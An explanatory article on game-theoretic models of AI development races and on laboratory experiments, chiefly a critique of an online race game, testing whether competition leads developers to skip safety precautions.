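# Laboratory experiments on developers' safety choices

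## Why safety choices are studied with experiments

In laboratory experiments on developers' safety choices, people make decisions about a risky technology under incentives that a researcher has set. In some, the researcher pays participants to play rival companies in a race. In others, participants decide as a board member, manager or engineer would. Most of this work is about whether competition makes a developer skip safety work that it would otherwise do.

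In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several rival firms voiced support. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, point out that each firm may still reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead. If developers act on this reasoning, the amount of safety work they do depends on market conditions as well as their intentions. If the reasoning is mostly an excuse, rules aimed at competition will do less than their supporters hope.

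### What company records leave open

The first problem with studying AI companies directly is that there are very few of them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) lists six signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety agreement of September 2026, and one of them, Nvidia, is mainly a chip maker. To compare safety spending under weak and strong competition, a statistician would want data on hundreds of firms.

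Companies also make these decisions in secret. Outsiders see the products a company ships and the documents it chooses to publish. Tests that were never run leave no trace, and outsiders rarely see the meetings where someone proposed another month of testing and was turned down.

Even with full access to a company's files, researchers would struggle to tell what caused a safety choice. Suppose a company cuts its testing period from six months to two in the year a rival overtakes it. In the same year, it has also appointed a new head of research, its testing tools have become faster, and it is testing a different kind of model from the last one. Any of these could explain the shorter test. Shorter testing could also be a cause of competition rather than a result of it, since a company that tests less releases its products sooner and puts more pressure on its rivals.

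To measure how a rival affects a company's safety choices, researchers would ideally compare the company with itself in the same month with one rival fewer. Nobody can observe this, and researchers can't randomly assign rivals to AI companies, but they can do so for people in a small artificial race. These people are usually not AI developers and the stakes are a few pounds, so whether the results hold outside the laboratory (their external validity) is a separate and difficult question.

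### Two models of the race

The experiments rely on theory for their design. A model of a race specifies the players, what each can choose and what each stands to gain, and predicts what players who care only about those gains would do.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random from 0 to *μ*, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow the team down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. Here *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's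 success is as bad as a disaster. The larger *μ* is, the more the outcome of the race depends on differences in capability rather than on how much safety each team gives up.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. The easiest case is the one in which no team knows any capability, including its own. Let every team have the same safety level *s*, and let one of them consider shaving off a sliver *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it would have won anyway one time in *n*, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk *ε* of wrecking its own success, which costs *ε*/*n*. Gain and cost balance at

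*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at full safety if that number exceeds 1. This is where the number of rivals comes in. With more teams, each is less likely to win anyway, so its own precautions protect it less often, while the reward for edging ahead stays the same.

If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams take more care and weak ones take risks. If every team knows every capability, the leader only has to deter the runner-up from taking risks to win. To overtake a leader with safety level *s* and a lead of *Δ*, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*, which is then its expected payoff. Letting the leader win gives the runner-up *s*(1 − *e*). The two payoffs are equal when *s* = *Δ*/*e*, so the leader takes more precautions when its lead is larger, and close races are more dangerous.

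The formulas in the paper give the following chances of disaster for *μ* = 2 and full enmity:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities at all | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams generally raises the risk of disaster when teams know either no team's capability or every team's, although a race with zero risk can stay at zero up to a point as teams are added. When teams know only their own capability, adding teams lowers the risk once capability matters enough. At *μ* = 6 and an enmity of one half, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from about 2.1% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks and the strongest of five is seldom weak.

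Danger also rises down the rows as teams have more information, a result that surprised the paper's authors. Ignorance is always the safest state in their model. The other two rows can switch order when enmity is low and *μ* is small, so that a race in which everyone knows everything is safer than one in which each team knows only about itself.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that performs a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of getting there first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. Being first is worth a great deal, but a catastrophe hurts every firm, including any that stayed out of the race. If a given pool of industry resources is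 spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to bring catastrophe when it arrives.

The model also has a critical market size. Achieving AGI has positive expected value for a firm below that size and negative expected value above it, yet above it the firms still race. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would reach a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. As an invented example, suppose success is worth 8 to the winner and nothing to the loser, a catastrophe is worth −10 to every firm, and the first firm to achieve AGI causes a catastrophe half the time. Achieving AGI first is then worth 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 10 = −1, while watching a rival do so is worth −5. Each firm would prefer that nobody achieved AGI, which is worth 0, but no firm can ensure that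 alone, so each races because −1 is better than −5.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using different mathematics. Its model has a "suicide region" in which competitive pressure forces firms to invest despite negative projected returns. The agreement gives some reason to trust the algebra, but it is not evidence about behaviour, because both models assume a large prize for the winner and a catastrophe that everyone shares.

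### What an experiment could test

Researchers can recreate much of this in experiments where people play for money. They can separately vary four factors from Armstrong and colleagues' model: the number of rivals, what players know about one another, the size of the leader's lead, and how much a player loses when a rival succeeds. They can also run a starker test, drawn from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, of whether people keep racing when winning itself loses them money on average. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model also implies that a firm that convincingly commits to a slower, safer path will lead its rivals to slow down too. Experimenters can test this by letting some players make binding promises and observing how the others respond.

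Experiments with volunteers cannot measure everything in the models. They cannot determine how much enmity there is between real AI companies, how much a month of skipped testing raises the chance of disaster, or whether the industry is now above or below the critical market size.

The models also disagree with each other, and this is where experiments look most useful. Fudenberg and Koh describe both of the models above as static, meaning that firms decide only once. In their own game, two firms watch each other and can change speed at any moment, while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. When the danger is low, the firms race. When it is high, restraint is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not. In between, both are equilibria, and the mathematics does not determine which one real players would reach. If a firm can hide its internal progress for a while, restraint becomes harder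 to sustain, because a cheat can build up a larger lead before its rival responds. Knowledge of rivals therefore helps in this continuing race, although it is a danger in the one-shot race. An experimenter could run both kinds of race, with and without hidden progress, to see how real players behave.

Gan separates two motives for racing. A faster lab is more likely to win the contest for the prize, and each lab bears only part of the danger its speed creates. In Gan's illustrative model, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. A common limit on the share of computing power used for research would extend this to 69 months. The contest accounts for most of the difference in risk if one removes it before the other motive, but for much less if one averages over both orders of removal. However, Gan sets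 the strength of the contest so that racing labs devote half their computing power to research. Because racing is an input to the model, the result cannot show that anyone would race. An experimenter could remove the prize and keep the shared danger, or keep the prize and make each player bear the full consequences of its own risks, and compare what people do.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Much of the argument about racing borrows a simpler game. In a prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same time, each does better by defecting whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if neither had defected. Here is a version with two developers and invented payoffs, A's first in each cell:

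| | B takes precautions | B skips precautions |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes precautions** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A skips precautions** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If developer B takes precautions, developer A earns 4 by skipping them and 3 by taking them. If B skips them, A earns 1 by skipping them and 0 by taking them. A earns more by skipping precautions whatever B does, so skipping is a dominant strategy. B has the same payoffs, so both skip precautions and earn 1 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had taken them.

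Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma is disputed. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper on the United States and China, begins with a single-shot prisoner's dilemma and adds complications that mostly make matters worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the same kind of matrix but rejects it, arguing that supporters of racing overrate the prize and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race too. The answer depends heavily on one cell of the matrix. Suppose a developer that skips precautions while its rival takes them earns 2 instead of 4, perhaps because a disaster would hurt it as well. Taking precautions is then the best reply to a careful rival, though skipping them is still the best reply to a careless one. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or stag hunt, in which two developers who trust each other have no reason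 to cheat.

Repeating the game also changes the strategies available to players. A player who expects to meet the same rival again can follow a conditional strategy, such as copying the rival's last move, and the prospect of retaliation may then restrain both players.

The researcher chooses the payoffs in an experiment, which limits what the results can establish. If participants skip precautions in a prisoner's dilemma, that shows how people respond to a prisoner's dilemma, but it can't show that AI companies are in one. The payoffs are also worth checking in each study, because they may differ from those of the classic game. For instance, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) uses a game in which the Unsafe move dominates the Safe one in each round, as in a prisoner's dilemma. But two Unsafe players earn more in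 the round than two Safe players do, whereas in the classic dilemma they would earn less.

### How an economic experiment works

An experiment could test, for example, Armstrong and colleagues' claim about the number of teams. When nobody knows any capability, *μ* = 2 and there is full enmity, their formula gives complete safety with two teams and a safety level of 0.4 with five. A researcher might recruit 700 people and have a computer randomly assign each to a race of two or a race of five. Every player picks a number between 0 and 1. The computer then draws the capabilities, finds the winner and determines by chance whether there is a disaster. A winner who avoids disaster gets £10, and everyone else gets nothing.

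The two versions of the race, called treatments, differ in one feature that the researcher sets, here the number of rivals. Participants are assigned to treatments at random, so cautious people, reckless people and people familiar with such games will be in both in about equal proportions. On average, the groups then differ only in the races they face, which lets the researcher attribute a difference in choices to the number of rivals. The direction of that difference usually matters most. If people choose a safety level of 0.8 with fewer rivals and 0.5 with more, their choices support the claim that more rivals mean less care, even if both numbers are far from the predicted ones.

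Not every study with treatments assigns participants at random. Fernández Domingos and Han's treatments differ in how much risk players' own Unsafe choices can bring on themselves. They ran the treatments on separate dates between June 2024 and July 2025, so the day people signed up determined which one they played. Among the participants whose choices they analysed, 67 of 97 in one treatment were South African, compared with 24 of 105 in another. Their main statistical models adjust for nationality, but adjustment can only account for differences that the researchers recorded.

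Paying participants according to their choices gives them a reason to treat the decision as real, and lets the researcher know roughly what they stand to gain. Fernández Domingos and Han paid a flat £2 for about twenty minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5 that depended partly on the players' choices and partly on chance. Such payments can't reproduce the stakes of a real catastrophe, because participants can lose no more than the day's earnings. Researchers can, however, choose who bears the loss. A private risk affects only the player who took it, while a collective risk affects everyone, including careful players. Both race models above assume collective risk.

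Participants also have to understand the rules, or their choices mean little. Experimenters therefore give them a comprehension check, a short test on the instructions, before the game. In the AI race experiment, 27 of the 471 recruits failed all five attempts and went no further. The check removes noise, but it leaves a sample of people who are good at reading instructions.

When there is no real effect, about one comparison in twenty still passes the usual threshold of statistical significance, so a researcher who makes enough comparisons will find a difference by chance. To show which comparisons they planned, researchers can pre-register a study by putting their hypotheses and planned analysis on public record before collecting the data. Analyses chosen afterwards are exploratory. They can be good science, and are often the interesting part of a paper, but they suggest ideas more than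 they test them. Fernández Domingos and Han registered a comparison between two levels of risk in May 2024 and added a third level after seeing that people did not behave as their original model had implied, so comparisons with the third level carry less weight than the registered one.

The last element is framing, the story and labels attached to the game. A researcher can call the two choices "A" and "B", or tell participants that they run companies and are choosing between safe and unsafe development. Participants may behave differently under the two framings even if the payoffs are identical, because a word like "unsafe" has its own associations.

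### From the laboratory to the workplace

Economists commonly sort experiments using a scheme that Glenn Harrison and John List proposed in *Field Experiments* (2004). The scheme has four classes, based on who takes part, how much of the real task the experiment keeps, and whether participants know they are in an experiment. As a hypothetical example, experiments in all four classes could study the decision whether to run another safety test before releasing a product.

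In a conventional laboratory experiment, students choose between options A and B on a screen. B pays more but carries a chance of losing everything, and nobody mentions technology. The researcher has tight control and learns how students respond to incentives.

An **artefactual field experiment** keeps the abstract game but changes the subject pool, the group participants come from. Software safety engineers, instead of students, choose between the same "A" and "B". If they choose as the students did, that is some reason to think students are an acceptable stand-in for engineers in this kind of choice.

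In a **framed field experiment**, engineers do a task that resembles their real work. They receive a file on an unreleased product, with test results, a deadline and news of a competitor's launch, and their pay depends on how the release turns out. They bring their professional habits to the task, but they also know they are being studied, and people under observation may take more care than usual.

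In a **natural field experiment**, developers don't know they are being studied. For example, an app store might show a randomly chosen half of its developers a notice that similar apps are about to launch, then count how many in each half run the optional security scan before publishing. The developers are doing their ordinary jobs with their own money at stake.

The AI race experiment is close to the artefactual class, though it does not fit any of these classes exactly. Fernández Domingos and Han call it a framed behavioural experiment, and it does have a story about rival companies. But the players were members of the public recruited online, so the experiment lacks the professional knowledge that gives a framed field experiment much of its value.

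With each step down the list, the decision looks more like a real one and the researcher has less control over it. The last step is especially hard to take when studying AI developers. A company would have to let outsiders randomly change how it handles safety, and if the change led to skipped tests, the public could bear the consequences without having agreed to take part.

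## The AI race experiment with people playing rival companies

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled teams racing to dominate a field of AI. Fernández Domingos and Han turned the model into a game that two strangers can play online for money. The game is the most direct laboratory test so far of the idea that competition makes developers careless, but its results are harder to interpret than the title of their paper suggests.

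### The model behind the game

In the model, a team needs a fixed number of development steps, *W*, to win its field. A team that follows safety procedures completes one step per round and pays a cost *c* each time. A team that ignores them avoids the cost and moves *s* times as fast. In every round the teams share a market benefit *b* in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish takes a prize *B*, which is far larger than *b*. An unsafe team has a probability *p* of suffering a setback that wipes out its earnings. A team that ignores safety procedures half the time runs half the risk. An unsafe team may also be found out in any round, in which case it loses that round's benefit.

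Suppose the race is short, so that little matters besides the prize. Two safe teams split *B* after *W* rounds and earn *B*/2*W* each per round. Two unsafe teams finish in *W*/*s* rounds, and each keeps its winnings with probability 1 − *p*, so each averages *s*(1 − *p*)*B*/2*W*. Safe development is better for the pair when *s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, which means

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

What the teams will do is a separate matter. Han and colleagues do not assume that teams calculate their best move. They simulate a population of 100 teams that race in pairs and tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. To find which of two strategies is more likely to take over such a population, one adds up what each earns against itself and against the other. A safe team earns *B*/2*W* against another safe team and almost nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe team earns *s*(1 − *p*)*B*/2*W* against its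 own kind and twice that against a safe team, because it takes the whole prize. Safe development therefore spreads when 3*s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, or

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If unsafe teams move one and a half times as fast as safe ones, the two conditions divide races into three zones:

| Zone | Chance of a setback | Better for the two teams | What spreads by imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
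| Dilemma | 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe |
| Compliance | above 78% | Safe | Safe |

Han and colleagues conclude that short races need regulation only in the dilemma zone. In the compliance zone the teams are careful anyway, and in the innovation zone rules would slow down teams that gain from speed. This conclusion is based only on the racers' own payoffs. They also model shared setbacks, but the damage is spread only among the racers, and the zones of a short race stay the same. If the model included a public that bears losses without competing for the prize, the innovation zone would presumably shrink.

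As the number of teams grows, the dilemma zone expands and the compliance zone disappears, because a large group is more likely to contain one unsafe team that wins. In very long races, the earnings from each round outweigh the distant prize, and the dilemma can reverse, with imitation favouring safe strategies in some conditions where the teams would earn more by taking risks.

The journal version, *To Regulate or Not* (2020), adds that a race may begin simply because people believe there is one. In the experiment, the instructions told participants they were racing, so they did not have to judge this for themselves.

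### The rules

The instructions asked the two players to act as stakeholders, "each representing a different company participating in a technological race". The company that had taken more steps by the end would achieve "technological supremacy". The instructions did not mention AI.

In each round both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. The choices also earned them units of experimental money:

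| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player plays Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

These numbers come from the older model. The two companies share 4 units in proportion to their speed, and a Safe player then gives up 1 unit for its precautions. If an Unsafe player moves at speed 1.5 and a Safe player at speed 1, the Unsafe player gets 2.4 units and the Safe player gets 1.6, or 0.6 after precautions. A player earns 1.4 units more by choosing Unsafe instead of Safe, whatever the rival does.

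Each race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so players could not wait for a known last round to play Unsafe. The expected length was nine rounds, but the instructions gave it as ten, an arithmetic error that Fernández Domingos and Han noticed only when they analysed the data.

The winner received 100 units, worth £2, and tied players received 50 each. The winner's prize was much larger than anything a player could earn from the rounds.

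The winner could also suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the maximum private risk (10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. For example, a player who won a nine-round race after six Unsafe choices, under a maximum of 60%, had a 40% chance of a setback. Players who tied each faced their own risk of a setback. A player who lost the race faced no such risk, however often they had chosen Unsafe.

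Players could see both sides' previous moves, earnings, accumulated risk and progress. Real companies rarely know this much about each other.

The experiment also drops the older model's monitoring of players and its link between speed and the length of the race. In the older model, two unsafe teams reach the prize in two-thirds of the time two safe teams need. In the experiment, the race ends at random, so a faster company improves its own position without making the technology arrive sooner. Applying Han and colleagues' two conditions to the experiment's payoffs moves the boundaries of the zones to about 13% and 66%. The three treatments still fall in different zones, with the 10% treatment in the innovation zone, the 60% treatment in the dilemma zone and the 90% treatment in the compliance zone.

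### What the payoffs favour

At the expected length of nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 units each, 9 from the rounds and 50 from the shared prize. A player who always chooses Unsafe against an always-Safe rival is certain to win and has 9 × 2.4 + 100 = 121.6 units before the setback draw. Multiplying this by the chance of avoiding a setback gives an expected payoff of 109.4, 48.6 or 12.2 units, depending on the treatment.

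| Player's strategy | Rival's strategy | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Safe first, then copy the rival | Always Unsafe | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

At 10% there is hardly a safety problem, since two players who always choose Unsafe earn slightly more than two who always choose Safe. At 60% and 90%, both would do much better if they chose Safe.

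The fourth row shows an oddity of the rules, which is that a player can earn more by narrowly losing than by tying. A player who opens with Safe and then copies an always-Unsafe rival chooses Unsafe in every later round but finishes half a step behind. That player loses the prize but avoids the setback draw, keeping 0.6 + 8 × 2 = 16.6 units. When the maximum risk is 90%, this is more than the 6.8 units from matching the rival throughout and tying.

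The paper's supplement reports the equilibria among four strategies. Always Safe and Always Unsafe never change their move. Conditionally Safe opens with Safe and Conditionally Antisocial Safe opens with Unsafe, and both then copy the rival's last move. At 10% and 60%, the only equilibria are combinations of Always Unsafe and Conditionally Antisocial Safe, so both players choose Unsafe in every round. At 90%, the only equilibrium has both players using Conditionally Safe, so neither chooses Unsafe.

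Always Safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels, because a rival can choose Unsafe once, return to Safe and win by half a step. In a nine-round race at the 90% risk level, one Unsafe choice carries a 10% chance of a setback and is worth about 99 units, compared with 59 for staying Safe.

The result at 90% depends on how ties are treated, and the supplement is inconsistent about this. One sentence applies the risk only to a tied player's half of the prize, while the formula for two always-Unsafe players applies it to all their earnings. According to the participants' instructions, a player who had a setback would lose everything, which matches the formula and the table above. But if tied players kept their earnings from the rounds, two always-Unsafe players at 90% would expect 23 units each, more than the 16.6 from dropping behind, so mutual Unsafe play would also be an equilibrium.

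The equilibrium also depends on limiting players to four strategies. Suppose a player facing a Conditionally Safe rival at 90% chooses Safe four times, Unsafe in round five and Safe from then on. The race then has a 20% chance of ending immediately, with this player half a step ahead. Otherwise the rival retaliates once and they tie. The expected total is about 61 units, slightly more than 59, so a player could profit by waiting and then choosing Unsafe once, even where the theory predicts complete safety.

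### The registered comparison

The 471 recruits came through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and 340 of them finished the experiment. The largest group that did not finish, 87 people, ran out of time before the race began. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs, with an average age of 28.5. About 44% were South African and 11% Polish.

The data supported neither of the registered hypotheses, which were that players would choose Safe more often at 90% than at 60% and that their attitudes to risk would predict their choices.

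From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time in the 60% treatment and 56.4% of the time in the 90% treatment. The difference is tiny and opposite to the predicted direction (*p* = 0.84). With samples of this size, the true difference could still be about six percentage points either way, so the result rules out a large effect but not a modest one. It also counts against the theory in the supplement, which implies that participants would always choose Unsafe at 60% and never at 90%.

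To measure attitudes to risk, the experimenters first asked each participant to choose one of six gambles. The safest paid 28 units for certain, and the riskiest paid 2 or 70 on a coin toss. This choice did not predict Unsafe play in any of the reported models. The estimates suggest that people who chose riskier gambles played Unsafe slightly less, but they are too close to zero to mean much.

Attitudes to risk may still matter to safety decisions. One choice among six gambles is only a rough measure of a person's attitude to risk. It is also unclear which choice in the race is riskier. A player who expects to lose can choose Unsafe without any danger of a setback, and a player who chooses Safe may miss out on the prize, so a cautious person could reasonably choose either.

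Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% treatment because a revised model predicted clearer differences at low risk. The model allowed for people who open with Unsafe and then respond to their rival. In that treatment, participants chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time, about eight percentage points more than in the other treatments. The revised model had predicted a difference in this direction.

But this is weaker evidence than a successful prediction usually provides. The two comparisons with the 10% treatment are only barely significant, with *p*-values of about 0.049 after correction for multiple comparisons. The tests also treat all participants as independent even though the two members of a pair influenced each other, which makes the difference look more certain than it is. In the regressions, which account for the pairing and adjust for age, sex, risk attitude and the uneven mix of nationalities,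 neither of the higher-risk treatments differs significantly from the 10% treatment. Nationality had no significant effect in the regressions, so it may not explain the gap, but the groups were recruited on different dates and may differ in other ways.

The caption under the chart of Unsafe choices by treatment could also mislead readers, because it describes Unsafe play as significantly higher at 60% and 90% risk than at 10%. The reported averages and the signs of the test statistics in the same caption show the opposite. The averages must be right, since the discussion and the evolutionary model both rely on Unsafe play falling as risk rises.

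### What came before an Unsafe choice

The results did not support the registered hypotheses, so the paper's main findings come from exploratory regressions. These estimate how the odds of an Unsafe choice (the chance of Unsafe divided by the chance of Safe) varied with earlier events in the race.

The strongest pattern was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe when their rival had just done so. In the model that adds up the effects of each factor, the odds of choosing Unsafe were then about 2.4 times as high. For someone with an otherwise 50% chance of choosing Unsafe, that would raise the chance to about 70%.

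The finding is plausible because conditional strategies of this kind are common in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. But it could partly reflect most players drifting towards Unsafe as the race went on, which would make each player's choices appear to follow the rival's. The listed predictors do not include round number. Still, drift alone is unlikely to explain the result, because it should also have made a player's own last move a good predictor, and in this model that move predicted almost nothing.

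The supplement reports a different regression in which each pair has its own baseline rate of Unsafe play, the kind that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered for testing risk attitudes. The rival's last move matters less in this model. After a player's own Safe move, a rival's Unsafe move raises the odds of Unsafe by about a third, just short of the usual significance threshold (*p* = 0.057). A player's own Unsafe move nearly halves the odds of another. The supplement describes these results as agreeing with the main regressions, but the main regressions show no clear effect of a player's own last move. Both approaches suggest that people responded to their rivals, but their estimates of how strongly differ.

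Early choices also predicted later ones, a pattern the paper calls behavioural momentum. Players who opened with Unsafe had about 34% higher odds of choosing it later. The figure drops to between 23% and 24%, and is no longer significant at the usual level, once the model includes what happened in the previous round. This may be because an early choice locks people in, or because some people preferred Unsafe from the start.

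The evidence on race position is the most delicate, and the paper's title depends on it. In the simple additive model, players who were ahead were slightly *more* likely to choose Unsafe, although the effect is not significant. The finding that people play Unsafe when they fall behind comes from a more complicated model, in which the effect of race position can change with both players' last moves. That model gives a coefficient of −0.296 (*p* = 0.048), which applies only when both players chose Safe in the previous round. Adding the other terms gives the estimates for the remaining cases:

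| Previous round | Change in the odds of Unsafe for each step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | −26% |
| Player chose Safe, rival chose Unsafe | −8% |
| Player chose Unsafe, rival chose Safe | +19% |
| Both chose Unsafe | +23% |

Only the first row has a reported significance test. Unsafe made up 58% of all choices, so both players chose Safe in fewer than half of the rounds. After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimate is in the opposite direction, with leaders more inclined to choose Unsafe again.

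Two other estimates of the same coefficient also support a position effect. It is −0.238 when the model leaves out players' opening moves and −0.286 in the regression with pair baselines. These are similar in size, although neither is significant on its own. There is also reason to expect the regressions to understate the effect. Players get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so the leaders include more people who like that option and will keep choosing it. This would make leading look like a cause of Unsafe play even if falling behind were the real cause. The coefficient does become more negative when the model includes players' opening moves, which partly capture this preference.

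Even so, the result appears after only one kind of round, in one of several exploratory models, and barely passes the significance threshold there. It is a good reason to run another experiment, but much too weak to establish that falling behind drives unsafe development.

All of these models also leave most of the behaviour unexplained. Their pseudo-*R*², a measure of fit on which values between 0.2 and 0.4 are excellent, never exceeds 0.04. The paper rightly notes that low values are normal for noisy individual choices. Even so, knowing a player's position and the last round would help only a little to predict that player's next choice.

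### Fear or money

If trailing players do choose Unsafe more often, fear may not be the reason. A player too far behind to win could choose Unsafe just for the money, because it earns 1.4 extra units per round and the setback can't happen to a loser.

When the maximum risk is 90%, a player with a comfortable lead near the end of a nine-round race still earns about 1.4 units from one more Unsafe choice. But that choice also adds ten percentage points to the chance of losing roughly 110 units, an expected loss of about 11 units. A player who cared only about money would choose Safe when well ahead and Unsafe when hopelessly behind, which is the same pattern the paper attributes to fear of falling behind.

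Close races are less clear-cut, because a trailing player might still catch up and may pursue the £2 prize out of simple calculation. Fernández Domingos and Han partly accept this when they write that the race itself makes Unsafe attractive to a player who could recover from a disadvantage. Their abstract goes further and lists "fear of falling behind" among the sources of unsafe development.

The existing data could help separate the two explanations. When the maximum risk is 10%, the added risk from an extra Unsafe choice lowers a secure leader's expected payoff by only about 1.2 units, less than the choice earns. Leaders motivated by money should therefore have little reason to switch to Safe at 10% and a strong reason at 90%. A dislike of being behind would not obviously depend on the maximum risk. The published regressions do not test whether the effect of race position differs between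 treatments. Participants also explained their choices in their own words after the game, but Fernández Domingos and Han are leaving those answers out of the data they plan to release.

A new treatment could settle the matter more directly by exposing losers to setbacks too. If trailing players still chose Unsafe more often, the losers' current exemption from setbacks could not be the cause. Economists have used tournament experiments with other rules to study the related question of whether contestants who are behind take more risks.

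The winner-only rule also limits the comparison with AI development. In the game, only the winner risks an accident, but a real laboratory that is behind its rivals can still have a serious accident with an unsafe model.

### The evolutionary model

Fernández Domingos and Han use a second piece of mathematics to explain their results. They take the same four strategies and imagine a population of players who race in pairs and then revise what they do. A player compares earnings with another and is more likely to copy that player's strategy the larger its advantage. If strategies A and B earn *f*A and *f*B, a B player switches to A with probability

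1 / (1 + exp[−*β*(*f*A − *f*B)]).

The number *β* controls how much earnings matter. At zero, players switch at random, and at high values they nearly always copy the better earner. With a small probability *μ*, a player picks a new strategy without looking at earnings. The model calculates how common each strategy is in the long run.

With strong selection and little random switching, Always Unsafe dominates when the maximum risk is below about 20%, because the prize is worth the danger. Between about 20% and 60%, Conditionally Antisocial Safe dominates, because a player gains from opening with Unsafe but returning to Safe against a careful rival. Above about 60%, Conditionally Safe dominates, because opening with Unsafe is no longer worthwhile.

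In this form the model fits the experiment badly. It predicts almost constant Unsafe play until Conditionally Safe takes over and almost none afterwards, while real players chose Unsafe more than half the time even at 90%. To improve the fit, the paper raises the rate of random switching to 5% and finds the best-fitting selection strength at that rate. This moves the predicted rates towards the middle, and the model reproduces the direction of the treatment effect.

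The better fit is little evidence that people were using these four strategies, because any model of this kind would come close to the observed rates once it had enough randomness. With enough randomness, all four strategies become equally common, and by symmetry such a population chooses Unsafe exactly half the time, which is not far from the observed 56% to 64%.

The comparison also uses median rates of Unsafe play, and the paper emphasises a reduction at 90%. The average rates at 60% and 90% are practically the same, so the model's predicted boundary between zones of strategies, near 60%, is hard to find in people's choices.

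The model also does not independently support the claim about falling behind, because none of its strategies depends on race position. Fernández Domingos and Han describe the conditional strategies as stand-ins for a richer rule in which players respond to the distance between them, but the strategies only copy the rival's last move. If they can reproduce the treatment averages, those averages can be explained without any special reaction to being behind.

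The model is more useful for showing how the opening round can matter, as in three races that differ only in the players' first choices. When two Conditionally Safe players meet, they choose Safe forever. When two Conditionally Antisocial Safe players meet, they choose Unsafe forever, although both would follow a rival who switched to Safe. If one of each meets, they take turns choosing Unsafe, each punishing the other for doing so in the previous round.

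### What the authors concede

Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge several of these problems. They describe their central findings as exploratory and warn that the regressions show associations, since both players' last moves depend on everything that came before. They also list as limitations the shortness of the race, the simplicity of the four strategies and the absence of harm to anyone else. They do not mention that the winner-only setback could also explain the position effect, or that the effect is confined to rounds after mutual Safe play.

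The most important item on their list is that every treatment has the same rival, prize and advantage for speed, and only the maximum private risk changes. The paper concludes that policy should reduce competitive pressure, but the experiment never tested the effect of reducing it. That would take a treatment in which people develop the technology alone, the prize is smaller, or both companies receive the prize. Without such a comparison, nobody can tell how much of the 56% to 64% is due to competition. Some of it may come from the extra 1.4 units per round, which people would want even without a rival, or from playing a game for small sums in which the word "unsafe" describes no danger to others. The effect of that word is also unknown, because all participants saw the same labels.

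The experiment was meant to be a first step. Teesside University's *An empirical study of safe development behaviours*, the page for a project that started in May 2023, sets out a plan to study sanctions for unsafe behaviour, rewards for safe behaviour and safety agreements, none of which are in the published game. Agreements look especially worth testing because players seem to respond strongly to each other's last move. If two companies could bind themselves to play Safe in the first round, mutual copying might keep them playing Safe, or the first lapse might set off the same retaliation a few rounds later.

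## Experiments on contests, patent races and markets that cause harm

The AI race game held competition fixed, but economists have varied prizes, rivals and head starts in other games about patents, tournaments and markets. The players in these games are not told about AI.

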